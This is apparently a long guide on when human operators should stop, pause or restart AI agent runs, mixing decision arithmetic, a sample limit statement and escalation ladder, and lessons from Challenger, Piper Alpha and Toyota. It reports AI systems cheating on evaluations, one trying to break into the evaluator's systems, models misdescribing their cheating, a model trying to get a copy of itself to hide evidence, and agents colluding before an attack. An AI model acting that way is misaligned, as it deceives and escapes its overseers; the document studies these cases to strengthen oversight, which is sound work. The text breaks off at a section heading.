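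A 50% horizon would be a poor entry in that record because it is the task length at which the model fails half the time. An operator who acts on the model's output needs to know which tasks it almost never fails.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked five models to find a hidden string of characters by hacking into a simulated network, and set rules about which systems they could attack. Its July 2026 report found that every model tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives GPT-5.4's cheating rate as 14.1%. More capable models didn't cheat consistently more or less than others, which suggests that an employer can't predict a new version's behaviour from its higher scores.

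In one test, a configuration error had made the task impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the attempt could have succeeded if those systems had been less secure. A test set of only solvable tasks would not have revealed this behaviour, and people often give agents tasks that turn out to be impossible.

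Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable way to find out. When AISI asked models about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. AISI used another language model to search the records for cheating, and it treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because this monitor misses some cases. AISI staff also read transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and they know of no successful cheating in those results. That is reassuring about AISI's published scores, but few employers could check so thoroughly.

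METR also gives a reason to be cautious about relying on clean records. It found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR might be more worried by a later model that misbehaved much less, since that model could have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had told METR of incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR thinks outsiders would need deep access to a company's internal systems to tell a safer model from one that hides its failures better.

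### A completed limit statement

A limit statement puts the operator's limits and the system's tested range on one page. The invented example below covers the engineer and an agent that fixes software bugs. Its error rate includes the correction for failures that reviewers miss.

| | Limit statement |
|---|---|
| Operator | Evaluation engineer, night shift |
| May do alone | Start, watch and halt runs that stay within the limits below |
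| Not qualified to do | Judge whether the test network is secure; change its firewall; decide that an unexpected network request was harmless |
| Training and practice | Ten supervised runs; a practice halt within the last 90 days |
| System | Bug-fixing agent, version 3.2, with the instructions dated 4 September |
| Tested task | Finding and fixing planted bugs in copies of the company's own code |
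| Tested conditions | Closed test network; up to 20 agents at once; runs of up to 4 hours |
| Tools and permissions | Command line and code editor; no browser, internet access or passwords to other systems |
| What counts as a failure | Any attempt to contact an address outside the test network |
| Evidence | No failures found in 300 separate runs on different tasks. Reviewers found 45 of 50 planted failures. The true rate could still be about 1.1% of runs |
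| Who tested | The company's containment team; no outside check |
| Not tested | Impossible tasks; whether agents behave differently when they recognise a test |
| Evidence is void after | A new version or new instructions; any added tool or permission; more agents or longer runs; a different kind of task; a change to the network or its monitoring; any failure |
| Outside these limits | The engineer may decline to start the run. She tells the containment lead on call, who must decide before anyone starts it |
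| Signed | Head of containment and head of evaluation, 20 September; review due 20 December |

Suppose the engineer's manager now asks for a weekend run of 700 agents with a web browser. That would exceed the limits on the number of agents, the length of the run and the tools, and her manager can see this as easily as she can. If an agent instead makes an unexpected network request during an ordinary four-hour run, she can see from the statement that she isn't qualified to dismiss it as harmless, and whom to call.

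## Deciding whether the evidence justifies a stop

The engineer can see from the limit statement when a run has left its tested range, but she still has to decide whether one unexpected network request during an ordinary run justifies halting twenty agents. A short calculation shows how likely trouble has to be for a stop to be worth the disruption, and that probability is often lower than people expect.

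### Comparing the two costs

Let C be the cost of stopping, L the loss if the system fails, and p the probability of a failure that stopping would prevent. Stopping costs C for certain. Continuing usually costs nothing but occasionally costs L, so its average cost is p × L. The engineer should stop when

p × L > C, which is the same as p > C/L.

If stopping costs $20,000 and a failure would cost $10 million, the threshold is 0.2%, or one in 500, per task. The operator should therefore stop a task she thinks has a 0.3% chance of failing, even though it would almost certainly have gone well. If she stopped 500 tasks exactly at the threshold, about 499 would be false stops. The 500 stops would cost $10 million, the same as the one failure they prevented. A manager who judges her by her share of false stops will teach her to wait for far too much evidence.

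The inputs are easy to get wrong. If the $20,000 stop halts a night's batch of 100 tasks, she has to weigh it against the chance that any of them fails, and the threshold falls to about 0.002% per task. The cost of stopping also includes any harm the stop causes, such as infections a ward misses while its alert is off. L should include losses to outsiders, because otherwise an employer who pays for every stop but for few of the failures will set the threshold too high.

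The threshold depends only on how many times worse a failure is than a needless stop, so an employer can set it without putting a price on a patient's life, which many people dislike doing. The employer can ask how many needless stops it would accept to prevent one failure. If the answer is 500, the threshold is a 0.2% chance of failure.

### When a machine should decline to answer

The same rule determines when a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, should decline to answer. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces it to work by C. K. Chow in 1957. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer and c for declining. The classifier should answer only if the probability that its most likely answer is right is above 1 − c. If c is 0.2, that probability must be above 80%. With the engineer's costs, c is 0.002, so it must be above 99.8%.

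*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the decision depends only on whether the probability is above or below the threshold. If the threshold is 80%, the decision is the same at 88% as at 96%. This makes the engineer's job easier, since the engineer only has to judge whether the risk is above or below one in 500. The threshold can also differ from case to case, as it does in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). A nurse might reasonably be quicker to set aside a doubtful alert when a doctor is free to examine the patient.

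The main difficulty is that Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exactly right, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini et al., 2021) distinguishes two reasons to decline. In ambiguity rejection, the case resembles the training data but more than one answer is plausible, for example when a patient's fever fits both an infection and normal recovery from surgery. In novelty rejection, the case is unlike anything in the training data, for example when the patient is a child and all the training patients were adults. A classifier can be very confident about the child and still be wrong, so the nurse shouldn't treat its confidence as evidence that it works on children.

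Later work on "learning to defer" trains a system to pass some cases to a human. The system has to account for how well the human would do, because handing over a case only helps if the human is more likely than the system to get it right. The human's accuracy can change during a shift. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) deals with experts whose performance varies over time and cites related work on fatigue.

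Handing over the whole case can also be a mistake. In an artificial task in *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025), the machine is given one feature of each case and the human another, and neither can reliably pick the right one of four categories without the other's feature. The child welfare hotline was somewhat similar, since the tool had the records and the workers had information from the call. When the operator and the system have different information, combining it may be better than switching the system off.

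### How many clean trials are enough

If the engineer can't rely on the agents' own confidence, she can use their test record. Suppose that before any tests she considers every failure rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, an assumption that statisticians call a uniform prior. After n independent trials without a failure, she should give each possible rate p a weight proportional to (1 − p)ⁿ. The weighted average is the expected failure rate:

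∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2), with both integrals running from 0 to 1.

After 498 clean trials, the expected failure rate is 1/500 (0.2%), which is the threshold, so she can continue. One failure in those trials would double the expected rate to 0.4% and justify a stop.

A more cautious engineer would continue only when the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, roughly 3/n after n clean trials, is no higher than 0.2%. That takes about 1,500 clean trials. With the uniform prior, the chance that the true rate is above 0.2% is still about 37% after 498 clean trials and falls to about 5% after 1,500.

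Choosing the cautious rule has almost exactly the same effect as keeping the expected-cost rule and raising the loss from $10 million to $30 million. The extra caution seems reasonable if the failure would hurt strangers, if nobody could undo it, or if $10 million is only a guess. It is harder to justify if the company alone would bear the loss and could recover from it, because another thousand trials also cost money and delay a system that may be useful.

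The number of trials needed also depends on the prior. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative, puts more weight on rates close to 0 and 100%, and with it 249 clean trials are enough. Reasonable people could want anything from 249 to 1,500 trials for the same system at the same costs. An employer should settle the number before the tests begin, because once the results are in, each side can pick the method that suits it.

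### What a short pause changes

So far the engineer has had to choose between continuing and stopping permanently. But she can often pause for an hour while someone investigates, and this option considerably changes the calculation of whether to stop.

Suppose that after seeing the strange network request, she puts the chance of a breakout at 0.1%, which is below the threshold for a full stop. A one-hour pause costs $1,000 and lets the containment lead examine the network records. The lead's check detects 80% of real breakouts but also raises a false alarm in 5% of harmless runs, and any alarm triggers a full stop.

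| Option | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Continue | $10,000 |
| Stop for good | $20,000 |
| Pause and check | About $4,000: $1,000 for the pause, $1,000 for false alarms and $2,000 for breakouts that the check misses |

With these invented figures, pausing has the lowest expected loss when the chance of a breakout is between about 0.025% and 0.9%. Below that range she should continue, and above it she should stop at once. Justifying a pause takes about an eighth of the risk needed to justify a full stop.

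Pausing to check works only if the agents can do no harm during the pause and the check could change somebody's mind. If the manager intends to resume the run whatever the lead finds, the pause wastes $1,000.

### The night before the Challenger launch

Often nobody can tell whether a risk is above or below a threshold, and the decision then depends on who has to prove their case. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, tried to postpone the launch of Challenger. The boosters came in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas. Rubber stiffens in the cold, and the forecast for the planned launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). On the coldest previous launch, in January 1985, the rings had been at about 53°F (12°C), and more gas had blown past the first ring than on any other flight.

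The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Space Shuttle Challenger accident, took testimony from both sides. At about 8:45 p.m., Thiokol's engineers in Utah held a teleconference with NASA managers in Alabama and Florida. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended not launching below 53°F. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, rejected his reasoning. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was appalled but would not launch against Thiokol's advice.

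Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, couldn't quantify his concern when asked. He had been trying since October to get data on how quickly the rings regained their shape. Someone also pointed out that gas had leaked past a ring on a launch at 75°F, which weakened the argument that cold was to blame.

Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept arguing against the launch. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol returned to the call, said the data were inconclusive and recommended launching. A booster joint failed the next day, and all seven people on board died.

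Lund later testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, showed that this was impossible because five of the seals held even on that flight, so a proof that they would all fail would have been wrong. In The Public's Radio's *40 years after Challenger*, Brian Russell, another Thiokol engineer, similarly says that the engineers were claiming the risk had gone up a lot, while NASA wanted them to show that the rings would fail.

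Mulloy had reasons for his view. The shuttle had flown 24 times under the existing launch criteria, which set no temperature limit for the joints, and he thought a new limit might ground it until April. Rings had also sealed in two tests at 30°F, but those tests used a special device instead of a real booster joint, and the forecast was colder.

The 24 flights were much weaker evidence than they seemed. With a uniform prior, 24 clean trials give an expected failure rate of 1/26, or nearly 4%. Thiokol faced a $10 million penalty for a delay that its boosters caused. Even if the crew and the shuttle together had been worth only $1 billion, any risk above 1% would have justified a $10 million delay. This comparison is rough, because NASA had its own costs of delay and a uniform prior is pessimistic for a carefully engineered rocket. But the 24 flights were not really clean trials, because several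 had damaged the seals and none had taken place in such cold.

Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, told the Commission that the evidence was not conclusive, but that some of it pointed in the wrong direction and the forecast was "far from our experience base". Inconclusive evidence would have delayed the launch if NASA had required proof that it was safe, but the engineers had to prove that it was unsafe, so the launch went ahead.

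Lund and Boisjoly testified that the burden of proof was reversed in the O-ring dispute. The Commission itself concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their minds at NASA's urging to accommodate a major customer. Its finding about the burden of proof concerned a separate dispute on the morning of the launch, over ice on the launch tower. Rockwell, which had built the orbiter, told NASA that it could not assure a safe flight. NASA's managers did not take this as a recommendation against launching, and the Commission also found it ambiguous. The ice turned out not to have caused the accident. To avoid the same ambiguity, an operator who wants a run to wait should say "do not start it", and then give the reasons.

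Disputes about AI can take the same form. When the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict two models in June 2026, it cited a demonstrated way around their safeguards. According to Perez, Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm. Both sides could be right about the facts and still disagree about whether they justified a stop.

### Safety cases, and the objection that nothing would ever start

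Some industries deliberately put the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed, who must produce a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The argument requires evidence, so a lack of evidence is itself a reason to stop. The uniform prior has a similar effect because, before any trials, it gives an expected failure rate of 50%, which would justify stopping almost anything dangerous.

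Hastings-Woodhouse would require a safety case at several points in a model's development, including before its developers use it internally or give it access to more systems or data. She compares this with American nuclear regulation, under which a reactor's designers must show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. Engineers have to argue this from how the parts work and fail, because no company could run a reactor long enough to show it by observation. This is much harder for AI because nobody understands how a large model works internally nearly that well.

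Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that full safety cases for much more advanced models are not yet possible, and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary. One objection is that her standard would halt almost all new work. It could also be self-defeating, because a laboratory can't learn how its agents behave without running them. In medicine, a delay could deprive patients of a system that would have helped them.

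The best reply is that a company can reduce the evidence it needs by limiting what it starts. Suppose the engineer runs a few agents on a closed network and gives them no passwords and only copies of the data. If the worst likely loss falls from $10 million to $100,000 and stopping still costs $20,000, the threshold rises from 0.2% to 20%. Three clean trials would then satisfy the expected-cost rule, and about 15 would satisfy the cautious one. The company can add agents, hours and permissions in stages, and stop at any stage where it lacks the evidence to go on. In August 2026, OpenAI held back only its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, while it strengthened its safeguards, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported.

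The length of a stop can also be limited. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal, a pause started by junior staff would need approval from increasingly senior people to continue. An operator could then stop the system for an hour with very little evidence, but keeping it off for a month would require much more.

This reply doesn't fully answer the objection. Results from a closed network may not hold on the open internet, especially if the agents can tell that the small run is a test. Someone eventually has to take a step that the earlier evidence doesn't quite cover. The safety-case approach at least requires them to justify that step before taking it.

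### Triggers an operator can observe

An operator on a night shift can notice a missing log, but she can't calculate an expected failure rate from scratch. Her employer can work out beforehand how much a missing log should worry her.

A good trigger is much more common in dangerous runs than in harmless ones. Suppose the chance of a breakout is normally 0.02%, and logs go missing in 1% of harmless runs but in 20% of runs with a breakout. When a log goes missing, the chance of a breakout rises to about 0.4%, which is twice the threshold for a full stop and well within the range where a pause is the best option. If logs also went missing in 20% of harmless runs, the chance of a breakout would stay at 0.02% when a log was missing. In that case, the employer should fix the logging, because staff will soon learn to ignore the gaps.

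Employers won't have exact figures for most triggers, but they can rank them. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends setting the threshold for reporting a dangerous capability well below the threshold for a pause. The list below applies the same principle, so weaker signs warrant a report or a pause and stronger ones warrant an immediate stop.

| What the operator sees | Why it matters | Minimum response |
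|---|---|---|
| A task, setting or software version outside the tested range | The test record doesn't cover it | Don't start; escalate |
| An unexplained success, such as solving a task that should be impossible | The system may have cheated or used access that nobody knew it had | Pause until someone can explain it |
| Unapproved access to a file, account or network address | Harm may already have begun | Stop |
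| A lost or incomplete log | Nobody can check what the system did, and an agent may have deleted the record | Pause until someone explains the gap |
| Messages between agents that should be working separately | OpenAI's agents found a way to communicate before they attacked Hugging Face | Stop |
| A halt command that works late or not at all | The next attempt may fail when it matters more | Stop by another route |
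| A system that urges staff to skip a check or leave it running | A capable model might learn to manipulate its overseers, as Hastings-Woodhouse warns | Pause; bring in someone who hasn't been dealing with it |
| Output that contradicts what the operator can see | One of them is wrong, and the same fault may affect other cases | Set the output aside; report it |
| No one on shift who can judge the output | Human oversight exists only on paper | Decline the task; escalate |
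| A limit that someone has waived more than once | The limit may no longer restrain anyone | Escalate to someone who didn't grant the waivers |
| A known fault that staff have stopped recording | Nobody can see whether it is getting worse | Record it; escalate |

The last two are easy to miss because nothing new happens on the day. In July 1985, after a seal failed on an earlier shuttle flight, NASA placed a formal constraint on later launches. Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger, and the senior officials responsible for the launch knew about neither the constraint nor the waivers. His project also didn't class erosion of the O-rings as an anomaly, so it never entered the system that tracked anomalies between flights. The damage kept recurring without a disaster, and people came to accept it, a pattern the sociologist Diane Vaughan later called the "normalization of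 deviance".

A single waiver of a limit can be sensible, and an operator may not know whether the sixth is more dangerous than the first. But anyone can count waivers, so an employer can make a second consecutive waiver of the same limit an automatic trigger.

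## Who may stop what, for how long, and who decides next

An operator who spots one of these triggers still needs the authority to act on it. Suppose the engineer is watching twenty agents at 3 a.m. and finds a gap in the log. Her laboratory could give stop-work authority to everyone, give it only to a few named people such as the containment lead, or let anyone halt a run briefly but require senior approval for a longer stop.

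When more people have the authority to stop an AI system, there are more false stops but fewer missed ones. Letting anyone stop it briefly is usually the best compromise, because a false stop that lasts an hour is much less disruptive than one that lasts a week. But somebody then has to decide what happens when the hour is up, and even careful stop-work procedures can be vague about that.

### One person to stop, five to restart

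SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory in California, which Stanford University runs for the US Energy Department, lets every worker stop work that threatens imminent danger. SLAC's *Stop Work Procedure* (2025) has 22 steps. If a technician sees a colleague about to open an electrical cabinet that may still be live, the main ones are:

1. The technician warns anyone at risk and asks the colleague to stop, taking care not to create a new hazard.
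2. The colleague must stop safely, even if the hazard is only a perceived one.
3. They discuss it. If they agree that there is no imminent danger and the work is still within its approved scope, it can continue.
4. Otherwise, the colleague reports the stop to the supervisor who authorised the work. If the danger isn't imminent, the supervisor can fix the problem and authorise the work again.
5. If the danger is imminent, the supervisor calls an internal emergency number, tells the department head and fills in a stop-work form. The building manager puts the equipment in a safe state. An associate laboratory director informs the laboratory's director and the Energy Department.
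6. After any investigation, the supervisor updates the safety measures. The department head, a safety coordinator and the chief safety officer must all agree to a restart.
7. The associate director authorises the restart, and the building manager releases the work.

One person can therefore stop the work, but restarting it after an imminent danger requires five signatures. This imbalance makes sense when a mistaken restart could kill someone and an unnecessary stop only delays the work by an afternoon.

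An AI laboratory would need to change several details of this procedure. It has no deadlines, so a stop could last for weeks because one manager is away. Anyone involved can appeal against a restart, but the appeal goes to the associate director and the chief safety officer, who have both just approved the restart. The technician isn't on the list of people who receive the completed form, and may never learn what the investigation found. The department head has to keep the form for only 90 days, which makes it hard to notice a fault that recurs every six months.

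The engineer's biggest problem is in step 4. A gap in the log is worrying, but she could hardly call it an imminent danger. Under SLAC's procedure, the supervisor who authorised her run would decide whether to resume it and wouldn't need anyone else's signature.

### One person in charge of the restart

American rules for offshore oil and gas are simpler. *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)*, in the online federal regulations (eCFR), requires companies to let all personnel, including contractors, stop work or decline a task when there is an "imminent risk or danger", meaning one that could reasonably be expected to cause death, serious injury or significant environmental harm. The worker who objects doesn't have to be the person at risk. Anyone told to stop must do so immediately, and the person in charge of the job must make sure that it stops in an orderly way.

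Each facility also has one person with "ultimate work authority", who makes the final decisions about its operations. Work may resume when this person determines that the danger is over or never existed, and someone must record the decision in writing as soon as practicable. The company must ensure that everybody always knows who holds this authority, including when it passes to someone else. A laboratory could do the same by displaying the containment lead's name on every engineer's screen and updating it at each handover.

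This is much faster than collecting five signatures, and everyone knows whom to call. But the person who can declare a stop unnecessary may also have to meet a production target. One signature seems enough when a competent person can inspect the hazard directly, such as a leaking valve. Nobody can inspect an agent that way, so a second signature from outside the project is probably worth the delay.

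### Piper Alpha and the platforms that kept producing

On 6 July 1988, gas exploded on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, starting a disaster that killed 167 people. Two platforms connected to it by pipeline, Tartan and Claymore, kept producing oil while Piper burned, Claymore for about an hour. Their oil flowed into the same export pipeline as Piper's, so their pressure helped push oil back out of Piper's broken pipes and into the fire.

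Each platform had its own manager, and nobody on them was clearly in charge of all three. Claymore's manager tried to consult his company's onshore office before shutting down production. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, concluded in 1990 that the managers of Claymore and Tartan were poorly prepared for an emergency on a platform connected to their own.

An earlier shutdown might not have saved Piper, because the pipelines between the platforms held a lot of high-pressure gas and the first one burst about twenty minutes after the explosion. But the managers could not have known this, and waiting did not make anyone safer.

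American offshore rules address part of this problem. When several facilities are attached or close together and working on the same operation, the company must name one person with authority over all of them. That might not have helped on Piper Alpha, because Claymore was roughly 20 miles away and the two platforms shared a pipeline network more than a single operation.

The engineer's agents could be in a similar position, running on a cloud company's servers and using a customer's accounts. Perez warns that stopping such a system at one point may leave it running elsewhere. The laboratory, the cloud company and the customer should agree beforehand on one person who can order all three to stop. Each should also be free to stop its own part without asking, as Claymore's manager needed to do. If the customer sees the agents misusing its accounts, it should cut them off before calling the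 laboratory.

### The unilateralist's curse

The main theoretical argument against letting everyone stop a system comes from *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), by the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg. It concerns groups in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. One example is a team of scientists who have accidentally created a dangerous virus and must decide whether to publish. If each scientist decides alone, the findings will come out if just one of them overestimates the benefits, even if all the others are rightly against it. The larger the group, the more likely it is that somebody makes a big enough mistake.

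When anyone can stop a run, the decision falls to whoever is most worried. Suppose that a full stop is justified only if the chance of a breakout is above 0.2%, and the true chance is 0.1%. Each engineer's estimate is within a factor of two of the truth about two-thirds of the time, and is as likely to be too high as too low. A single engineer has a 16% chance of wrongly concluding that the run should stop. With three engineers who judge independently, the chance that at least one does so is 40%, and with twenty it is 97%. If the twenty pooled their estimates and acted on the average, they would almost never stop the run by mistake.

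Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position talk to one another first, or give some weight to what the rest of the group would do. That is good advice for scientists who can wait a week to publish a paper, but the engineer's agents keep running while she consults her colleagues. She can solve this by pausing the run before the discussion.

### How many people should be able to stop a run

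If each of n people has a probability q of stopping the run on a given shift, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them stops it is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If 200 people could stop the run and each did so wrongly on 0.1% of shifts, there would be a false stop on about 18% of shifts. But a laboratory might still want several people to have the authority. If three people see a real hazard and each acts with probability 0.3, the same formula gives about a 66% chance that someone stops the run, compared with 30% if only one of them is allowed to.

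The length of the stop determines which effect matters more. Take the invented costs from the calculation about pausing: $20,000 for a full stop, $1,000 for a one-hour pause and $10 million for a breakout. Suppose also that a breakout threatens on one shift in 1,000, and that three people are in a position to see it coming. Extending the authority from one of those three to all 200 staff has these average effects per shift:

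| What staff can order | Breakout losses prevented | Cost of false stops |
|---|---|---|
| A full stop | About $3,600 | About $3,600 |
| A one-hour pause, followed by the containment lead's check | About $2,900 | About $360 |

The pause prevents less because the lead's check misses one breakout in five, but it still saves about eight times what it costs. Giving everyone the power to order a full stop only breaks even.

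These figures assume that people act independently of one another. In practice, people who work together tend to make the same mistakes. A misleading alarm might appear on one shift in ten and give each of the 200 people a 1% chance of stopping the run. Each person would still stop wrongly on 0.1% of shifts, but the false stops would cluster on the shifts with alarms, so only about 9% of shifts would have at least one.

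The same thing happens with real hazards, where it does more damage. The three people who could see a breakout coming probably had the same training and are looking at the same screens. Suppose each person acts on half of hazards with probability 0.6, and nobody notices the other half. Each person still acts 30% of the time on average, but the chance that someone stops the run falls from 66% to 47%. If all three always react the same way, it is 30%, the same as with one person. People may also hold back because they expect someone else to act, as the riders at Davis station may have done.

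A laboratory gains less than it might expect from giving more people the same screen and the same authority to stop the agents. It would do better to include someone with different information, such as a network administrator who can see traffic that the engineers can't. It has little reason to include staff who never see the agents at work. Limiting the authority to the 20 people who do see them, instead of all 200, would reduce false stops from 18% of shifts to 2% without excluding anyone who might notice a breakout. Everyone else needs a quick way to reach one of the 20.

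### What happens after someone pulls Toyota's cord

According to a 1992 Toyota booklet quoted in Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026), a car factory worker who notices something wrong pulls a rope or presses a button. A numbered lamp lights up on a large signboard, and a supervisor hurries to that station. Meanwhile, the line keeps moving until it reaches the next "fixed position", the end of one complete job. Hastings-Woodhouse and many others cite this system, known for its andon cord, more simply as a case in which any worker can stop production.

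Lean Blog's *No, One Toyota Worker Can’t Stop the Whole Factory* (2026) draws on a handbook by Jeffrey Liker and David Meier to put the delay between a worker pulling the cord and the line stopping at perhaps 5 to 30 seconds. In most cases, the team leader fixes the problem and pulls the cord again within that time, so the line never stops. Otherwise, only one segment of the line stops. Small stocks of unfinished cars between the segments, totaling no more than about ten minutes of production, keep the rest of the factory running for a while.

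The delay has a safety benefit as well as an economic one. At the fixed position, workers along the line have all finished a task, whereas stopping them halfway through could cause new mistakes. An agent halted in the middle of a change might similarly corrupt a database. But an agent with internet access can do a lot of damage in 30 seconds. Perez distinguishes hard stops, which revoke a system's identity and authorisations, from soft stops, which take away permissions or tools. A laboratory could cut the agents' outside connections at once but let them finish writing to a local file.

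Toyota's delay can be this short because help is close by. According to AllAboutLean, a website about manufacturing, each team leader looks after only four or five workers, is usually no more than fifty feet away, and may take about fifteen seconds to arrive. Many organisations copy the cord without providing a team leader to respond. Mark Graban, who writes Lean Blog, has seen a hospital route its "stop the line" calls to an email inbox, or to a phone that sometimes goes to voicemail. A containment lead asleep at home can't arrive in fifteen seconds, so the engineer's pause has to take effect without the lead and last until the lead answers.

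It is unclear how often workers pull the cord. Schifferes (2007), in *The triumph of lean production*, reported for the BBC that workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled it 2,000 times a week. Gemba Academy, a training company, cites Toyota's virtual tour as saying they pull it 5,000 times a day, which is more than twelve times as often over a five-day week. The two figures may come from different years or count different things, and neither shows how often the line stopped. By either count, workers at the plant ask for help very often. At a new Ford truck plant in Michigan, workers pulled their cord only twice a week, which Schifferes attributed to generations of mistrust between workers and managers.

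Frequent short stops can be efficient. *Analysis of Andon Type Transfer Production Lines* (Li and Blumenfeld, 2005) modelled production lines that workers can stop by pulling a cord, for General Motors, and found that stopping to fix a problem is the better choice when repairs are quick. If every pull led to a three-day investigation, Toyota would have to discourage its workers from using the cord.

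### A pause that becomes harder to extend

In the government AI project that Hastings-Woodhouse imagines, any technical employee can order a halt to a training run. The order goes to one senior person on duty, the point of contact, who carries it out without anyone else's agreement. Hastings-Woodhouse would rotate this job among senior staff and keep whoever holds it away from the model, in case the model has become persuasive enough to talk them out of stopping the run.

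The people who asked for the pause then have to justify it. Within the hour, they might send a report to the project's compliance and risk monitoring teams. If the threat seems credible, the matter goes to the project's board and a senior government official within several more hours. The board makes the final decision to extend the pause or resume training. Before training resumes, the technical teams must present a safety case to the board. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests requiring more than a simple majority to resume. On a five-member board that needs four votes, any two members could keep the run halted.

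She takes seriously the risk that someone might use a pause to sabotage the project. One alternative would be to let junior staff request a pause but not impose one, and have the compliance or risk monitoring team review each request quickly. That review might still be too slow, because experts disagree about how fast a model could get out of control, and she mentions a speculative scenario in which it takes hours or even minutes. She concludes that the most cautious policy is to let all staff pause the project immediately, and that requiring senior approval to continue a pause beyond the first hour should reduce the risk of sabotage.

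That answer is fairly convincing for a single pause, since a saboteur who can delay a run by only an hour achieves little. But the saboteur could pause it again an hour later. The project could prevent this by requiring a second person's agreement before anyone pauses the same run twice on the same evidence. New evidence should still justify a new pause without that agreement. Otherwise, an honest engineer whose first warning turned out to be wrong could not pause the run alone if a second problem appeared.

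Relying on a single point of contact is a more serious weakness. In Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal, the President could also order a halt, but the order would have to go through the same person, because the data centre would have no outside connection and could not be shut down remotely. If that person is ill or asleep, nobody else has a clear way to stop the run. The job therefore needs a deputy and regular practice. Hastings-Woodhouse describes US government exercises that aim to deliver urgent intelligence messages in under ten minutes, and a laboratory could time its practice stops in the same way.

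The proposal also leaves unclear what happens if a deadline passes without a decision. Longer pauses need approval, which suggests that the run would resume, but resuming also needs approval, which suggests that it would stay halted. For a training run, staying halted is the better default because the main harm is delay. It also gives managers who want the run to continue a reason to decide. If the run resumed by default, they could end any pause by not responding.

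### Settling a technical dispute

Sometimes a pause ends in a disagreement that more senior managers are no better able to resolve. For example, the engineer might think an agent deleted part of the log, while the head of evaluation thinks the disk was full.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission handles such disputes through its Differing Professional Opinions process, which Hastings-Woodhouse recommends as a model. An employee who believes, for instance, that the agency is overlooking a possible safety failure at a power plant can submit a case. A panel of three people reviews it, ideally subject experts from outside the employee's chain of command. The employee can stay anonymous by having a surrogate present the case, and can appeal if the decision doesn't address the concern. In an AI project, Hastings-Woodhouse would consider drawing the panel from the internal audit team.

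This improves on SLAC's appeals because the reviewers haven't already approved the restart. It would also have been fairer to the Thiokol engineers, whose own senior managers ruled on their objection to the Challenger launch. But three experts need time to read the evidence and question people, and they could hardly have done that properly in the half hour Thiokol took. The process therefore works only if the disputed activity stays paused until the panel finishes.

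A surrogate can't hide the identity of the only engineer on a night shift. A panel should report whether an agent probably deleted the log, but it should leave managers or board members to decide how much risk the laboratory should accept with other people's computers, since they will have to answer for that decision.

### A sample escalation ladder

The ladder below is an invented example for the engineer's laboratory. Times run from the moment of the pause.

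| Deadline | Who must act | What they can do | If nobody acts in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Anyone who watches the run | Pause it, which cuts the agents' outside connections at once | The pause needs no approval |
| 10 minutes | Containment lead on call | Confirm that the agents have stopped, and start a check | The deputy takes over |
| 1 hour | Containment lead | Resume if the check explains what happened, or extend the pause to 8 hours | The run stays paused and the case moves up |
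| 8 hours | Heads of containment and evaluation, jointly | Resume, with changes if necessary, or extend to 3 days | The run stays paused and the case moves up |
| 3 days | Chief safety officer and a senior manager from outside the project | Resume, or extend to 14 days and ask a panel of three to settle any technical dispute | The run stays paused and the case goes to the board |
| 14 days | The board, with the panel's report | Resume, or cancel the run | The laboratory cancels the run, and anyone who wants to start it again must make a new safety case |

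Three further rules apply at every stage. Nobody who approved the original run may decide alone to resume it. Whoever decides to resume it must first give the engineer the reasons, and if she still objects, she can appeal once to the next level up while the run stays paused. The laboratory keeps a record of every pause, including five-minute ones, for at least two years.

Other workplaces would need different deadlines and defaults. The nurse's hospital could hardly leave its infection alert off for 14 days. During a pause, staff would have to check every patient by hand, and a doctor might need to decide within the hour whether the ward has enough people to keep doing that until morning.

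## Stopping and restarting work at AI laboratories

OpenAI's staff had to decide several times in the summer of 2026 whether to halt a run. Each time before the attack on Hugging Face, they either let the agents continue or restarted them within days. This is probably the best-documented case of such decisions at an AI laboratory, because OpenAI published a detailed timeline on 26 August. The timeline is the company's own account, although METR and Redwood Research, both nonprofits, investigated the agents' behaviour separately.

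### The warnings before the attack

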